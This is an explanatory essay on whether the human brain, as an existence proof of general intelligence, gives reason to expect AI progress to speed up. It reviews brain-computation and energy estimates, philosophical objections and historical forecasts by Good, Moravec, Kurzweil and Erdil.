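# Does the existence of human intelligence give reason to expect AI progress to speed up?

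## What the argument says

People debating the future of artificial intelligence (AI) use the human brain as an existence proof, a working example showing that general intelligence is possible. General intelligence is the ability to handle almost any kind of mental work, and human-level AI would be a machine that does nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as people do. Since brains are physical objects that already do this, it is natural to think that a machine could too. Some forecasters go further and expect AI progress to be faster than its past trend as it nears the human level. They reason that a brain needs only limited computation, energy and experience, and that AI developers can now supply several of these in comparable amounts. This argument has several separate steps, some much better supported than others.

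### How AI systems learn

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very long calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network on text, developers feed it a passage and have it assign a probability to every word that might come next. They then calculate a penalty, called the loss, which is small when the network gave a high probability to the word that actually followed. (The usual loss is one bit if that probability was one half, and three bits if it was one eighth.) The training program works out whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers it. After enough text, the network predicts well and can translate or answer questions, although no programmer wrote rules for either. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and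 the program strengthens whatever led to success.

This arithmetic is called compute. Its unit is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation, and a computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Running the finished model takes further operations each time. Developers also make algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that give the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from these better methods.

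*Why AGI Is Closer than You Think* (2023), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, put the growth of training compute for milestone models at 4.2 times a year and said that algorithmic progress was doubling effective compute roughly every nine months. Together those rates multiply effective compute about tenfold each year. To count as speeding up, progress would have to outpace this already steep trend.

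### The argument in five steps

Writers seldom lay out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from its parts, it runs like this:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. They do so with bounded resources.
3. AI developers are reaching, or have passed, several of those bounds.
4. What machines still lack is therefore a better learning algorithm, and evolution found one blindly.
5. So AI progress should exceed its past trend.

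The closest published version of the argument is Ege Erdil's essay *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Erdil lists four things that should together be enough to build a neural network for any cognitive task a human can do: about as much computing speed as a brain, as much training compute as a brain uses while a person grows up, as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime, and a training algorithm compact enough to fit in the genome and easy enough to find that evolution found it. He judges that developers can already supply everything except the algorithm for most tasks. He takes the absence of superhuman AI as evidence that current algorithms are worse than the brain's in many domains.

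The "therefore" in premise 4 holds only if that list is complete. If human intelligence also depends on having a body or growing up in a culture, a better algorithm might not be the only thing missing. Several critics raised roughly this objection to the philosopher David Chalmers's case for human-level AI. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that engineers could put an AI system in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. This answers the doubt about whether human-level AI is possible, but it gives less support to premise 4, because a simulated upbringing would take computation that Erdil's list leaves out.

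### Whether the brain's example carries over to machines

Premise 1 concerns brains, and someone has to connect it to computers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave two arguments for the connection.

His emulation argument has three premises. The first is that the human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. The second is that people will before long be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The third is that if they emulate it, there will be human-level AI. He concludes that human-level AI will arrive before long, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents this.

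According to the evolutionary argument, evolution produced human-level intelligence through a mechanical process, without forethought. People can plan ahead, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He named software as the biggest bottleneck. So a person can accept both of his arguments and still expect no acceleration.

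The evolutionary argument also has a gap, which Carl Shulman and Bostrom identified in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Even if evolution produced intelligence without much difficulty, it follows that engineers can manage it too only if they are good enough at solving such problems, and the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than evolution. The paper also describes a selection effect. Only beings that evolved intelligence can ask how likely it was to evolve, so every civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, however unlikely that was. Partly because of this, Chalmers relied mainly on emulation in his reply and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. This is a problem for the five-step argument, because premise 4 relies on evolution.

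A more basic objection is that thought is not computable. The physicist Roger Penrose, developing a 1961 argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, starts from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains the steps. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for a moderate amount of arithmetic, one can write a sentence that in effect means "the rules cannot prove this sentence." If the rules proved it, they would have proved a falsehood, so they cannot prove it, and it is true. A computer that generates theorems corresponds to some such set of rules, so it can never derive its own Gödel sentence. Lucas and Penrose claim that a human can see that the sentence is true. Penrose concludes that the mind does something no computation can do, and he looks for the source in quantum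 processes inside brain cells.

The weak step is the claim that we "can see" that the sentence is true. It is true only if the rules are consistent, and another of Gödel's theorems shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If a human mind were such a system, it could not prove its own consistency either. Mathematicians can also be confident and mistaken. A flawed proof of the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps, was published in 1879 and stood for eleven years. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) reviews the history of the argument and concludes that Gödel's theorems alone do not imply that the mind is non-mechanical.

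John Searle's Chinese Room, the other famous objection, has a different target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written instructions for answering Chinese questions. His answers are so good that people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough to produce understanding, not that the answers would be bad. He also holds that brains are machines that think.

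Chalmers replies that AI only has to match human performance. For his argument, he stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave. This seems the right standard for a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, and it is enough to set Searle's objection aside. Penrose's objection is harder to dismiss this way because he thinks humans can *do* something that computers cannot. Chalmers answers that even on Penrose's view the brain is a mechanical system, so engineers could in principle build artificial systems that use the same quantum processes. This preserves the possibility of human-level AI but not premise 3, because a brain of that sort would have no FLOP equivalent for developers to reach or pass. The five-step argument therefore works only if Penrose is wrong, and the logicians' replies give good reason to think he is.

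### From a bound to a faster pace

Premises 1 to 4 do not entail the conclusion. Suppose all four are true, and suppose also that finding the missing algorithm will take sixty more years of research at the present pace. There is no contradiction in this, and progress never exceeds its trend. The brain's example shows that a destination exists and limits what some parts of the journey must cost. To get a claim about speed, one has to add a cause that makes research more productive than before, or brings more of it. Several candidates are available:

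- AI systems could take over part of the work of designing AI, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner.
- If developers already own more computing power than a brain-like algorithm needs, then finding such an algorithm would raise performance without any wait for new hardware.
- Human writing and other records of human behaviour contain much of what evolution and culture worked out, and a network that trains on them can skip some of that search.
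- Developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training or on running the model, and they can share one training run among any number of copies.
- A modest change in ape brains may have been enough to produce human abilities, in which case a modest change in AI systems might have a similarly large effect.
- Visible success could draw in more money and more researchers.

A cause of this kind raises progress above the existing trend only if it is new or getting stronger. For example, developers have trained networks on human text for years, so any speedup from doing so is already in the trend that forecasters extrapolate.

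### What "speeding up" could mean

People who agree that AI progress will speed up can mean different things. The simplest prediction is that AI capability will grow by more each year. For example, systems that used to improve by ten points a year on a fixed scale would start to improve by fifteen, then twenty.

The yearly chance of reaching human level can rise even if the work does not speed up. Suppose someone has a thousand keys, one of which opens a door, and tries ten keys a day. The chance of success on the first day is 1 per cent. After fifty days of failure it is 2 per cent a day, and after ninety days it is 10 per cent, although the person still tries ten keys a day and the door is still locked. If the search for a brain-like algorithm resembles this, human-level AI could become more likely every year while all the usual measures of progress stay on trend.

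AI could also make a single jump, or discontinuity, in which one advance is worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. The old pace may well resume afterward. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such a jump will happen. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, he says AI is unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for human-level systems to arrive without much warning. Someone could share that view and still expect steady acceleration.

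Erdil makes all three predictions in his essay. He writes of "abrupt accelerations of progress", expects many discontinuities over the coming decade, and calculates a probability of human-level AI by 2030. That probability is like the chance of finding the key, so even if it is correct, it gives little support to the other two predictions.

### Extrapolating the record or reasoning from the brain

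Erdil's essay mainly compares the two ways of forecasting behind the dispute. Forecasters can project forward from what AI systems have done so far and how fast they have improved. Or they can estimate how hard each task is from the brain's abilities and resource use, the supply of training data, and how hard it is to check whether an attempt at the task succeeded.

Erdil grants that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks which AI systems already do at some minimal level, but he argues that it doesn't help with tasks they cannot yet do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, programming and mathematics, all of which were prominent by 2025. Erdil also criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7 per cent to economic output over ten years.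 Acemoglu based it on the tasks that existing AI systems could take over, and Erdil thinks the result is reasonable for a technology that is just a better version of today's language models. These examples are good evidence that extrapolators misjudge which abilities will appear, but weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because new abilities can keep appearing at a constant rate.

The best-known extrapolation on the other side is Hanson's. He worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and returned to a conference in the field in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that over twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with similar experience roughly agreed. If twenty years covered 10 per cent of the distance, the whole distance would take 200 years at the same rate, leaving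 180. If they covered 5 per cent, it would take 400 years, leaving 380. Hanson's own summary was looser: at least a century, and perhaps a great many centuries, "at current rates of progress".

That estimate assumes a constant pace. If the 10 per cent figure is right but the pace doubles every ten years from then on, the remaining 180 years shrink to a little under forty. The estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied Hanson's method to the replies he had collected from about fifteen experts by 2017 and got a median of 372 years, counted from 2020. The same method applied to 107 replies from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers gave 36 years, and 67 per cent of the respondents to that survey said progress in their subfield was accelerating. Experience explains part of the difference, since the replies from the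 eight people in the larger survey with at least twenty years in their subfield gave 142 years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, pointed out that Hanson had no objective criterion for choosing his experts and asked people he happened to meet.

Estimates of progress also varied widely between subfields. One roboticist told Hanson that work on grasping objects had come less than 1 per cent of the way to human ability in twenty years, while specialists in constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet a list of conditions) said that machines had passed humans long ago. In 2013 a researcher in language processing put her field's progress at 20 per cent, which at a constant rate would leave eighty years to go. That projection is hard to reconcile with the language abilities Erdil could take for granted twelve years later.

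Impressive systems have not changed Hanson's view much. In a later comment he gave 2150 as a likely date, explaining that striking demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950 and that people, himself included, are bad at judging how far is left to go. This fair warning also applies to Erdil's method of reasoning from the brain. The method replaces a researcher's impression of the distance with quantities such as operations per second, which helps only to the extent that anyone knows those quantities.

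## How much computation, energy and experience a human brain uses

Premise 2 of the argument is that brains use bounded resources. How much this helps a forecaster depends on how well we know the bounds. A brain's power use is easy to measure, but its computation is much harder to measure because a brain has no speed rating, and estimates span many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

### Counting spikes and synapses

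The most detailed estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than thirty experts. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He tried four methods and put most weight on the one that starts from the brain's cells.

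A brain contains about 100 billion neurons, which signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a branching fibre to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The estimate then goes as follows, with 1e15 standing for a 1 followed by fifteen zeros:

1. A brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second.
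3. Between 1e13 and 1e15 spikes therefore arrive at synapses every second.
4. A simple model of a spike's effect on the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Allowing up to 100 leaves room for complications.
5. The total is between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

A computer model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s across 100 billion neurons.

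Brains also learn, mainly by changing the strength of their synapses. Carlsmith's best guess is that this fits within the same budget, although he calls learning one of the largest uncertainties. More than half of the energy used by the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, goes into ordinary signalling. If energy is a rough guide to computation, including learning less than doubles the total. Neurons also send slower chemical signals, and other brain cells may process some information. He doubts that these add much computation, since most are slower, less precisely aimed or less frequent than spikes.

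Estimates of the brain's computation depend mainly on how much biological detail a model needs. If the model has to update every synapse once a millisecond, rather than only when a spike arrives, it must make 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second, each taking at least one FLOP. One research group trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, and scaling up the computation that network uses could put the whole brain at about 1e21 FLOP/s. But many neurons may do redundant work, which would let a model skip much of the detail. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing, but he concedes that the experts he happened to interview may also lean that way.

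Neuroscience cannot yet settle this question. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He also cites a study in which researchers applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated computer chip that they could observe completely. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processed information.

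### Three other methods

Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up the computation required to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this for the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which sends its output through about a million fibres. He assumed that each fibre requires detecting an edge or a movement ten times a second, and that each detection takes 100 calculations, which makes 1e9 calculations a second for the retina. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, volume or synapses, which gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations a second for the whole brain.

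But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. Estimates based on neural networks that predict its actual spikes are 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina and 1e16 to 1e20 for the whole brain. The retina estimate is at least ten thousand times higher than the one based on detecting edges and movement, though Carlsmith suspects that the networks use more computation than the retina's job requires.

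The summary that Open Philanthropy published alongside the report also gives an estimate based on the visual cortex. An efficient image-recognition network uses about 1e9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so a network working at that speed would use 1e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle estimate adds two assumptions that he describes as "very made-up". The first is that fully human performance would take 100 times more computation, or 1e12 FLOP/s, and the second is that the task occupies between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity. Dividing 1e12 by that share gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

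The third method multiplies an estimate of how quickly signals move around the brain by the usual ratio of computation to communication in supercomputers, a calculation done by AI Impacts. The fourth uses a physical limit on energy, explained below. The final column of this table shows each result multiplied by a billion seconds, or a little over thirty years.

| Method | FLOP/s | FLOP over a billion seconds |
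|---|---|---|
| Spikes and synapses | 1e13 to 1e17 | 1e22 to 1e26 |
| Retina, Moravec's calculation | 1e12 to 1e15 | 1e21 to 1e24 |
| Retina, neural-network models | 1e16 to 1e20 | 1e25 to 1e29 |
| Visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 | 1e22 to 3e26 |
| Communication | 1e16 to 3e17 | 1e25 to 3e26 |
| Energy limit | at most about 7e21 | at most about 7e30 |

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that a computer needs more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. The agreement between methods provides limited reassurance, because their ranges are so wide that some overlap was almost inevitable. Still, about 1e15 FLOP/s is a reasonable central guess, though it should not be treated as a measurement.

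### Enough bricks for a bridge

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain what his estimate does and doesn't show. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only bridge you know of contains 100,000 bricks. You can then be confident that 100,000 is enough, but you have learned little about the smallest number that would do, because you studied one bridge and not the theory of efficient bridge-building. Similarly, the brain is evidence that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence, but a more efficient design might need far less.

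Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks with nearly maximal efficiency while using most of its resources. If he is right, a machine that could do everything a brain can do would need resources close to the brain's own. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

It makes little sense to ask how many FLOP/s a brain "performs". A comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a computer rated at a million FLOP/s can take in a million pairs of numbers every second and return their sums or products. Nobody can do this in their head, however many signals pass through their synapses. Carlsmith avoids this problem by asking how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the brain's job.

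By this standard, computers have been able to do enough arithmetic for years. A chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could perform up to 1e14 FLOP/s, so ten of them could reach the central estimate. They would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it, which Carlsmith deliberately left out. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he could not store the roughly 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

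### A lifetime of learning

Running a trained system takes much less computation than training it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that takes about 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 1e19, a billion times more, to train. To estimate the equivalent of training for a person, Erdil multiplies 1e15 FLOP/s by the roughly one billion seconds in thirty years of life. This gives 1e24 FLOP, which he says the largest AI training runs passed around 2023. Published estimates for such runs have since reached about 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. That is about 500 times Erdil's figure for a person.

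Whether developers have passed the bound depends on how much computation the brain is estimated to perform. At 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of the range from spikes and synapses, a lifetime comes to 1e26 FLOP, and Grok 4's training computation still exceeds that, though only by a factor of five. It falls short by a factor of two at 1e18 FLOP/s, and by a factor of two thousand at 1e21. So premise 3 is probably true for computation, but someone who thinks the fine detail of neurons matters can reasonably reject it.

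The choice of thirty years matters much less. Counting only the first fifteen would halve the total, which is already uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The same billion seconds also limit how much experience a person can have learned from, and that experience includes far less language than developers give their models.

A newborn brain already has a structure and a way of learning. The calculated 1e24 FLOP is enough for a machine only if the machine starts with something equally good, which Erdil thinks developers still lack.

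### Energy and its physical floor

A brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to about 5,600 kilowatt-hours over a billion seconds. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) cites a graphics card of the time that performed 6.2 trillion FLOP/s on 250 watts. At that rate, 1e15 FLOP/s would take 40 kilowatts, 2,000 times as much as a brain uses. Chips have improved since then, but *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues 2026) still describes the brain as using orders of magnitude less energy to learn over a lifetime.

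Sandberg was answering the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had claimed that a computer matching the human mind would need over 10 terawatts, which is within a factor of two of humanity's total power use. Krauss thought closing the gap would take about 120 years of improvement. Sandberg calculated that, at an average computer's efficiency, this much power would support about 4e20 operations a second, which is higher than most estimates for the brain. At the same efficiency, Carlsmith's central estimate would require 25 megawatts. Krauss's argument therefore depends mostly on an unusually high estimate of how much a brain computes.

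Physics does set a floor on the energy cost of ordinary computing. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to roughly 3e-21 joules. Dividing 20 watts by that number gives about 7e21 erasures a second. If every FLOP erased just one bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could therefore perform at most 7e21 FLOP/s. (Sandberg gives a limit of 1.6e22, because he used less than half the energy per bit that the formula yields.)

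Carlsmith used this as his fourth method, though he does not consider it conclusive. The floor applies to erasing information, and in theory a computer can do complicated calculations while erasing almost nothing. A brain might also do in one low-energy physical step what a digital computer needs thousands of FLOP to imitate. He still thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computation than this limit.

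How close the brain's energy use comes to the physical minimum depends on what one counts as computation. Sandberg finds that it is within a factor of about 17 of the minimum if each synapse does as much computation as a detailed simulation of a nerve membrane. If one counts only the information that neurons lose as they fire, about one bit per spike, the brain uses roughly 100 billion times the minimum.

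Jess Riedel, a physicist whom Carlsmith consulted, thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit (Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert, another physicist Carlsmith consulted, also favoured a large gap between the brain and the limit, pointing out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery just to send a single bit along a fibre (Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

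### The dispute over Jacob Cannell's claim

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and computer hardware, argues that these comparisons measure the brain against the wrong limit. He claims that the brain is close to the *practical* limits for any conventional computer in energy efficiency, speed and memory bandwidth (how quickly it can move stored information). *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, quotes his attack on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit.

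Cannell gives three main reasons why the minimum energy use is higher. First, a switch working at Landauer's minimum would be wrong half the time, so reliable computing takes more energy. Second, a synapse does something like multiplication with a continuously varying signal, which takes many more charged particles than flipping a switch between 0 and 1. Third, signals have to travel along wires, which Cannell models as chains of tiny segments that each use a minimum amount of energy to pass on a bit. For about a billion metres of wiring carrying ten bits a second, he calculates that reliable signalling alone takes around one watt, which leaves little room to improve on the brain's 20 watts.

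The model of wires attracted the most damaging criticism. A wire loses energy mainly through electrical resistance, and the loss has no fixed connection to the number of bits the wire carries. For example, a steady current heats a wire but conveys no information. One critic calculated that an existing type of coaxial cable would lose less energy than Cannell's supposed minimum.

These exchanges were part of a small prize contest for checking Cannell's analysis. The organiser had been sympathetic to Cannell's ideas and had given a talk on them. At first he was unimpressed by DaemonicSigil's reply, writing in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* that it relied on exotic reversible computers, which Cannell had explicitly excluded. By the end he was "much more skeptical" of Cannell and thought the wire model "likely invalid", though he still found many of the points about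 design trade-offs sensible. He judged as a layman and awarded the prizes for new arguments, so the outcome carries less weight than a review by physicists would. The cable is still a strong counterexample to the claim about wiring, but it leaves the question of synapses open.

Cannell cares about this because it affects the pace of AI progress. If the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limit, chips can keep improving long after they match it. He estimates that this further improvement would take perhaps two decades at current rates, or much less if AI systems speed up the work. If the brain is already near the limit, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match it, and gains beyond the human level should come more slowly.

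That inference is weaker than it seems, even if Cannell is right about the physics. Machines do not have to be efficient to be useful. A commenter in the original contest thread noted that if an AI server as capable as a person used a thousand times the power of a brain, its electricity would still cost well below the local minimum wage. It would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A limit on the energy per operation also doesn't limit how many operations a task needs. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. Better methods could keep producing such gains after chips stopped improving.

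### What fits in the genome

The brain's initial design has to fit largely in DNA. The human genome is about 3 billion letters long, and each letter is one of four, so it can carry two bits. That gives the whole genome a capacity of at most about 750 megabytes. A brain has at least 1e14 synapses, so storing even one bit for each would take at least 12.5 terabytes, over ten thousand times more. DNA therefore cannot list the connections in an adult brain, and has to contain something more like instructions for growing a brain and changing it with experience.

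For this reason, Erdil says a learning algorithm as good as the brain's should be "much smaller than 100 MB". The corresponding part of an AI system is the code that sets up and trains the network. The trained weights, which take up far more space, are more like synapses. Training code is already compact, so its size is not what holds developers back.

The 750-megabyte cap is open to dispute. It could be lower, because much of the genome has no known function, and much of the rest builds livers and bones or keeps cells alive. But DNA does nothing without a living cell to read it, and the cell and the womb also influence how a brain develops, which is a reason for a higher cap.

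People also disagree about what kind of information the relevant part of the genome contains. It might be mostly one general learning rule, in which case AI developers could be a few good ideas away from something similar. Or it might specify many specialised circuits and instincts, like those that let a foal walk within hours of birth. Developers would then have to reproduce many separate pieces, or get training to produce them. The size of the genome is compatible with both possibilities. A small algorithm can also be hard to find, since a 10-megabyte file has 2 to the power of 80 million possible contents.

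### What one brain leaves out

The 1e24 FLOP estimate covers one brain for about thirty years, but very little of what an adult can do comes from one brain working alone. Carlsmith notes that many tasks require a body or rely on information processing outside the brain, and he estimates only the brain's share. Parents and teachers choose what a child sees and correct mistakes, and the total excludes the computation in their brains.

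Culture adds much more computation. A student can learn calculus in a year because other people spent centuries working it out. If her education draws on the lives of a thousand earlier people, at 1e24 FLOP each, their brains performed 1e27 FLOP in total, about twice the estimate for training Grok 4. AI systems also draw on earlier people's work by training on human writing, so counting this computation does not necessarily make their task a thousand times harder. But 1e24 FLOP is a poor estimate of the computation needed to produce the student's abilities from scratch.

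The figure for a lifetime of learning also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain a person is born with. Erdil counts evolution separately, as the computation needed to find the algorithm, and puts it at 1e45 FLOP at most, twenty-one orders of magnitude more than a lifetime of learning.

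## Forecasts that start from the brain's resource use

To turn an estimate of the brain's computation into a date, a forecaster has to add how fast computers are improving. Suppose a brain-like system needs R operations a second, the best available computer performs C, and computers gain g orders of magnitude a year. The wait in years is then

(log R − log C) / g

with logarithms to base ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this method in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He used Moore's law, which he stated as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months, and added that recent figures pointed to a doubling time as short as twelve. Those rates are 0.2 and 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. If the brain estimate is wrong by one order of magnitude, the date moves by five years at the slower rate and by a little over three at the faster one. Carlsmith's range for spikes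 and synapses, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, covers twenty years at the slower rate.

Bostrom specified that this calculation gives the time until computers have "sufficient raw power to match a human intellect", and that someone still has to write the software. The formula also holds g constant, so it doesn't include any acceleration, and forecasters who expected acceleration needed a separate argument for it.

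### Good, Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1970) expected an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far beyond any human intellect, in about 1994, give or take ten years. He based this date on the history of computers rather than on the brain, sorting that history into thirteen generations, with the last five still to come. The forecast's failure is therefore weak evidence against reasoning from the brain.

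An earlier forecast of his, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), is closer to the argument. In 1959 Good had guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5. The 1962 paper added a biological reason for optimism, which *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes at length. Good argued that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a human baby would cost many times more but would probably be within reach, and one like the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one, and science would develop explosively. Good guessed that this would happen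 in 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion.

Good predicted acceleration from the short evolutionary distance between lizards and people, and from machines that design machines. Neither step used the amount of computation in a brain. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, roughly his figure for the brain's neurons, engineers would have no idea how to connect them. This is premise 4 of the five-step argument, and because of it Shannon expected no spectacular results from imitating neurons for a decade or two.

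Hans Moravec based his forecasts on the brain's computation. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, using an estimate of 1e13 operations a second. A later paper, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, scales up his calculation for the retina by a factor of 100,000 and arrives at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 1e14 instructions a second. Moravec checked this estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is a weak check because nobody had measured that share, and a share of a thousandth would have fit an estimate of about 3 billion MIPS equally well.

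Moravec expected AI progress to speed up as cheap computers neared the brain's power. This is reasonable, because many more researchers can try out ideas once laboratories can afford a computer that powerful. His hardware forecast was good. Computers reached the power he had projected for 2010 in 2008, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Human-level AI did not follow, possibly because he compared the brain with the computation needed to *run* a finished system, not to train one.

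Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, thought Moravec's 1988 forecast still looked impressive, because most people at the time would have dismissed human-level AI as far off. That is a generous standard, since a forecast can be better than a dismissive consensus and still be wrong by decades.

In 1999, as Erdil recounts, the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's power at about 1e16 operations a second and combined this with Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. A secondary account, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), gives the 2029 prediction as computers that will "routinely pass the Turing Test", or pass for a person in conversation. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor later agreed on rules for one version of the test, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as a contest with three human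 judges, three human competitors and one AI. A machine could win this contest and still be unable to do much of the work that people do, so a pass in 2029 would not by itself mean that human-level AI had arrived.

The date also depends on which computer the forecast uses. Alexander mentions a Japanese supercomputer that could already perform 1e17 operations a second when he wrote, ten times Kurzweil's figure for the brain. A forecast based on the world's best machine would have given a date years earlier than one based on a machine an ordinary laboratory could buy.

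These forecasters also disagreed about whether the brain's example sets an earliest or a latest date for human-level AI. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge took it to set an earliest date. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, he thought it probably foolish to expect human-equivalent AI before hardware was as powerful as a brain, though he allowed a far-fetched possibility that less would be enough. In 1961, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than that computer. The brain is better evidence that a certain amount of computation is sufficient for human-level intelligence than that it is necessary.

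### Erdil's calculation of the search cost

Erdil's calculation concerns the missing learning algorithm. He estimated the chance that developers will find a good enough one by 2030:

1. All the computation spent on AI so far, probably between 1e26 and 1e30 FLOP, has not been enough to find the algorithm.
2. The search should cost at most 1e45 FLOP, his ceiling on the useful computation in the whole of evolution.
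3. Nobody knows where between these limits the cost lies, so every order of magnitude gets the same probability.
4. Total computation spent will grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which is three orders of magnitude.

Starting from 1e30, fifteen orders of magnitude are left to search, and three of those fifteen make up 20 per cent. (Starting from 1e26, the share is three out of nineteen, or 16 per cent.) Erdil halves the 20 per cent to allow for the model being wrong, which gives a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

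The same assumptions also give the chance of success in any one year. Let c be the number of orders of magnitude already covered, so that c is 30 when developers have spent 1e30 FLOP, and let g be the number they add each year. If the search has not succeeded yet, the cost lies somewhere in the remaining 45 − c orders, all equally likely. The chance that it lies in the part they cover next year is

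g / (45 − c)

A thousandfold rise in five years means g is 0.6, or about a factor of four each year. With c at 30, the yearly chance is 0.6 divided by 15, which is 4 per cent. Five years later c is 33, and the chance is 0.6 divided by 12, or 5 per cent. At this pace, the yearly chance would reach 10 per cent fifteen years after c was 30, at 1e39 FLOP.

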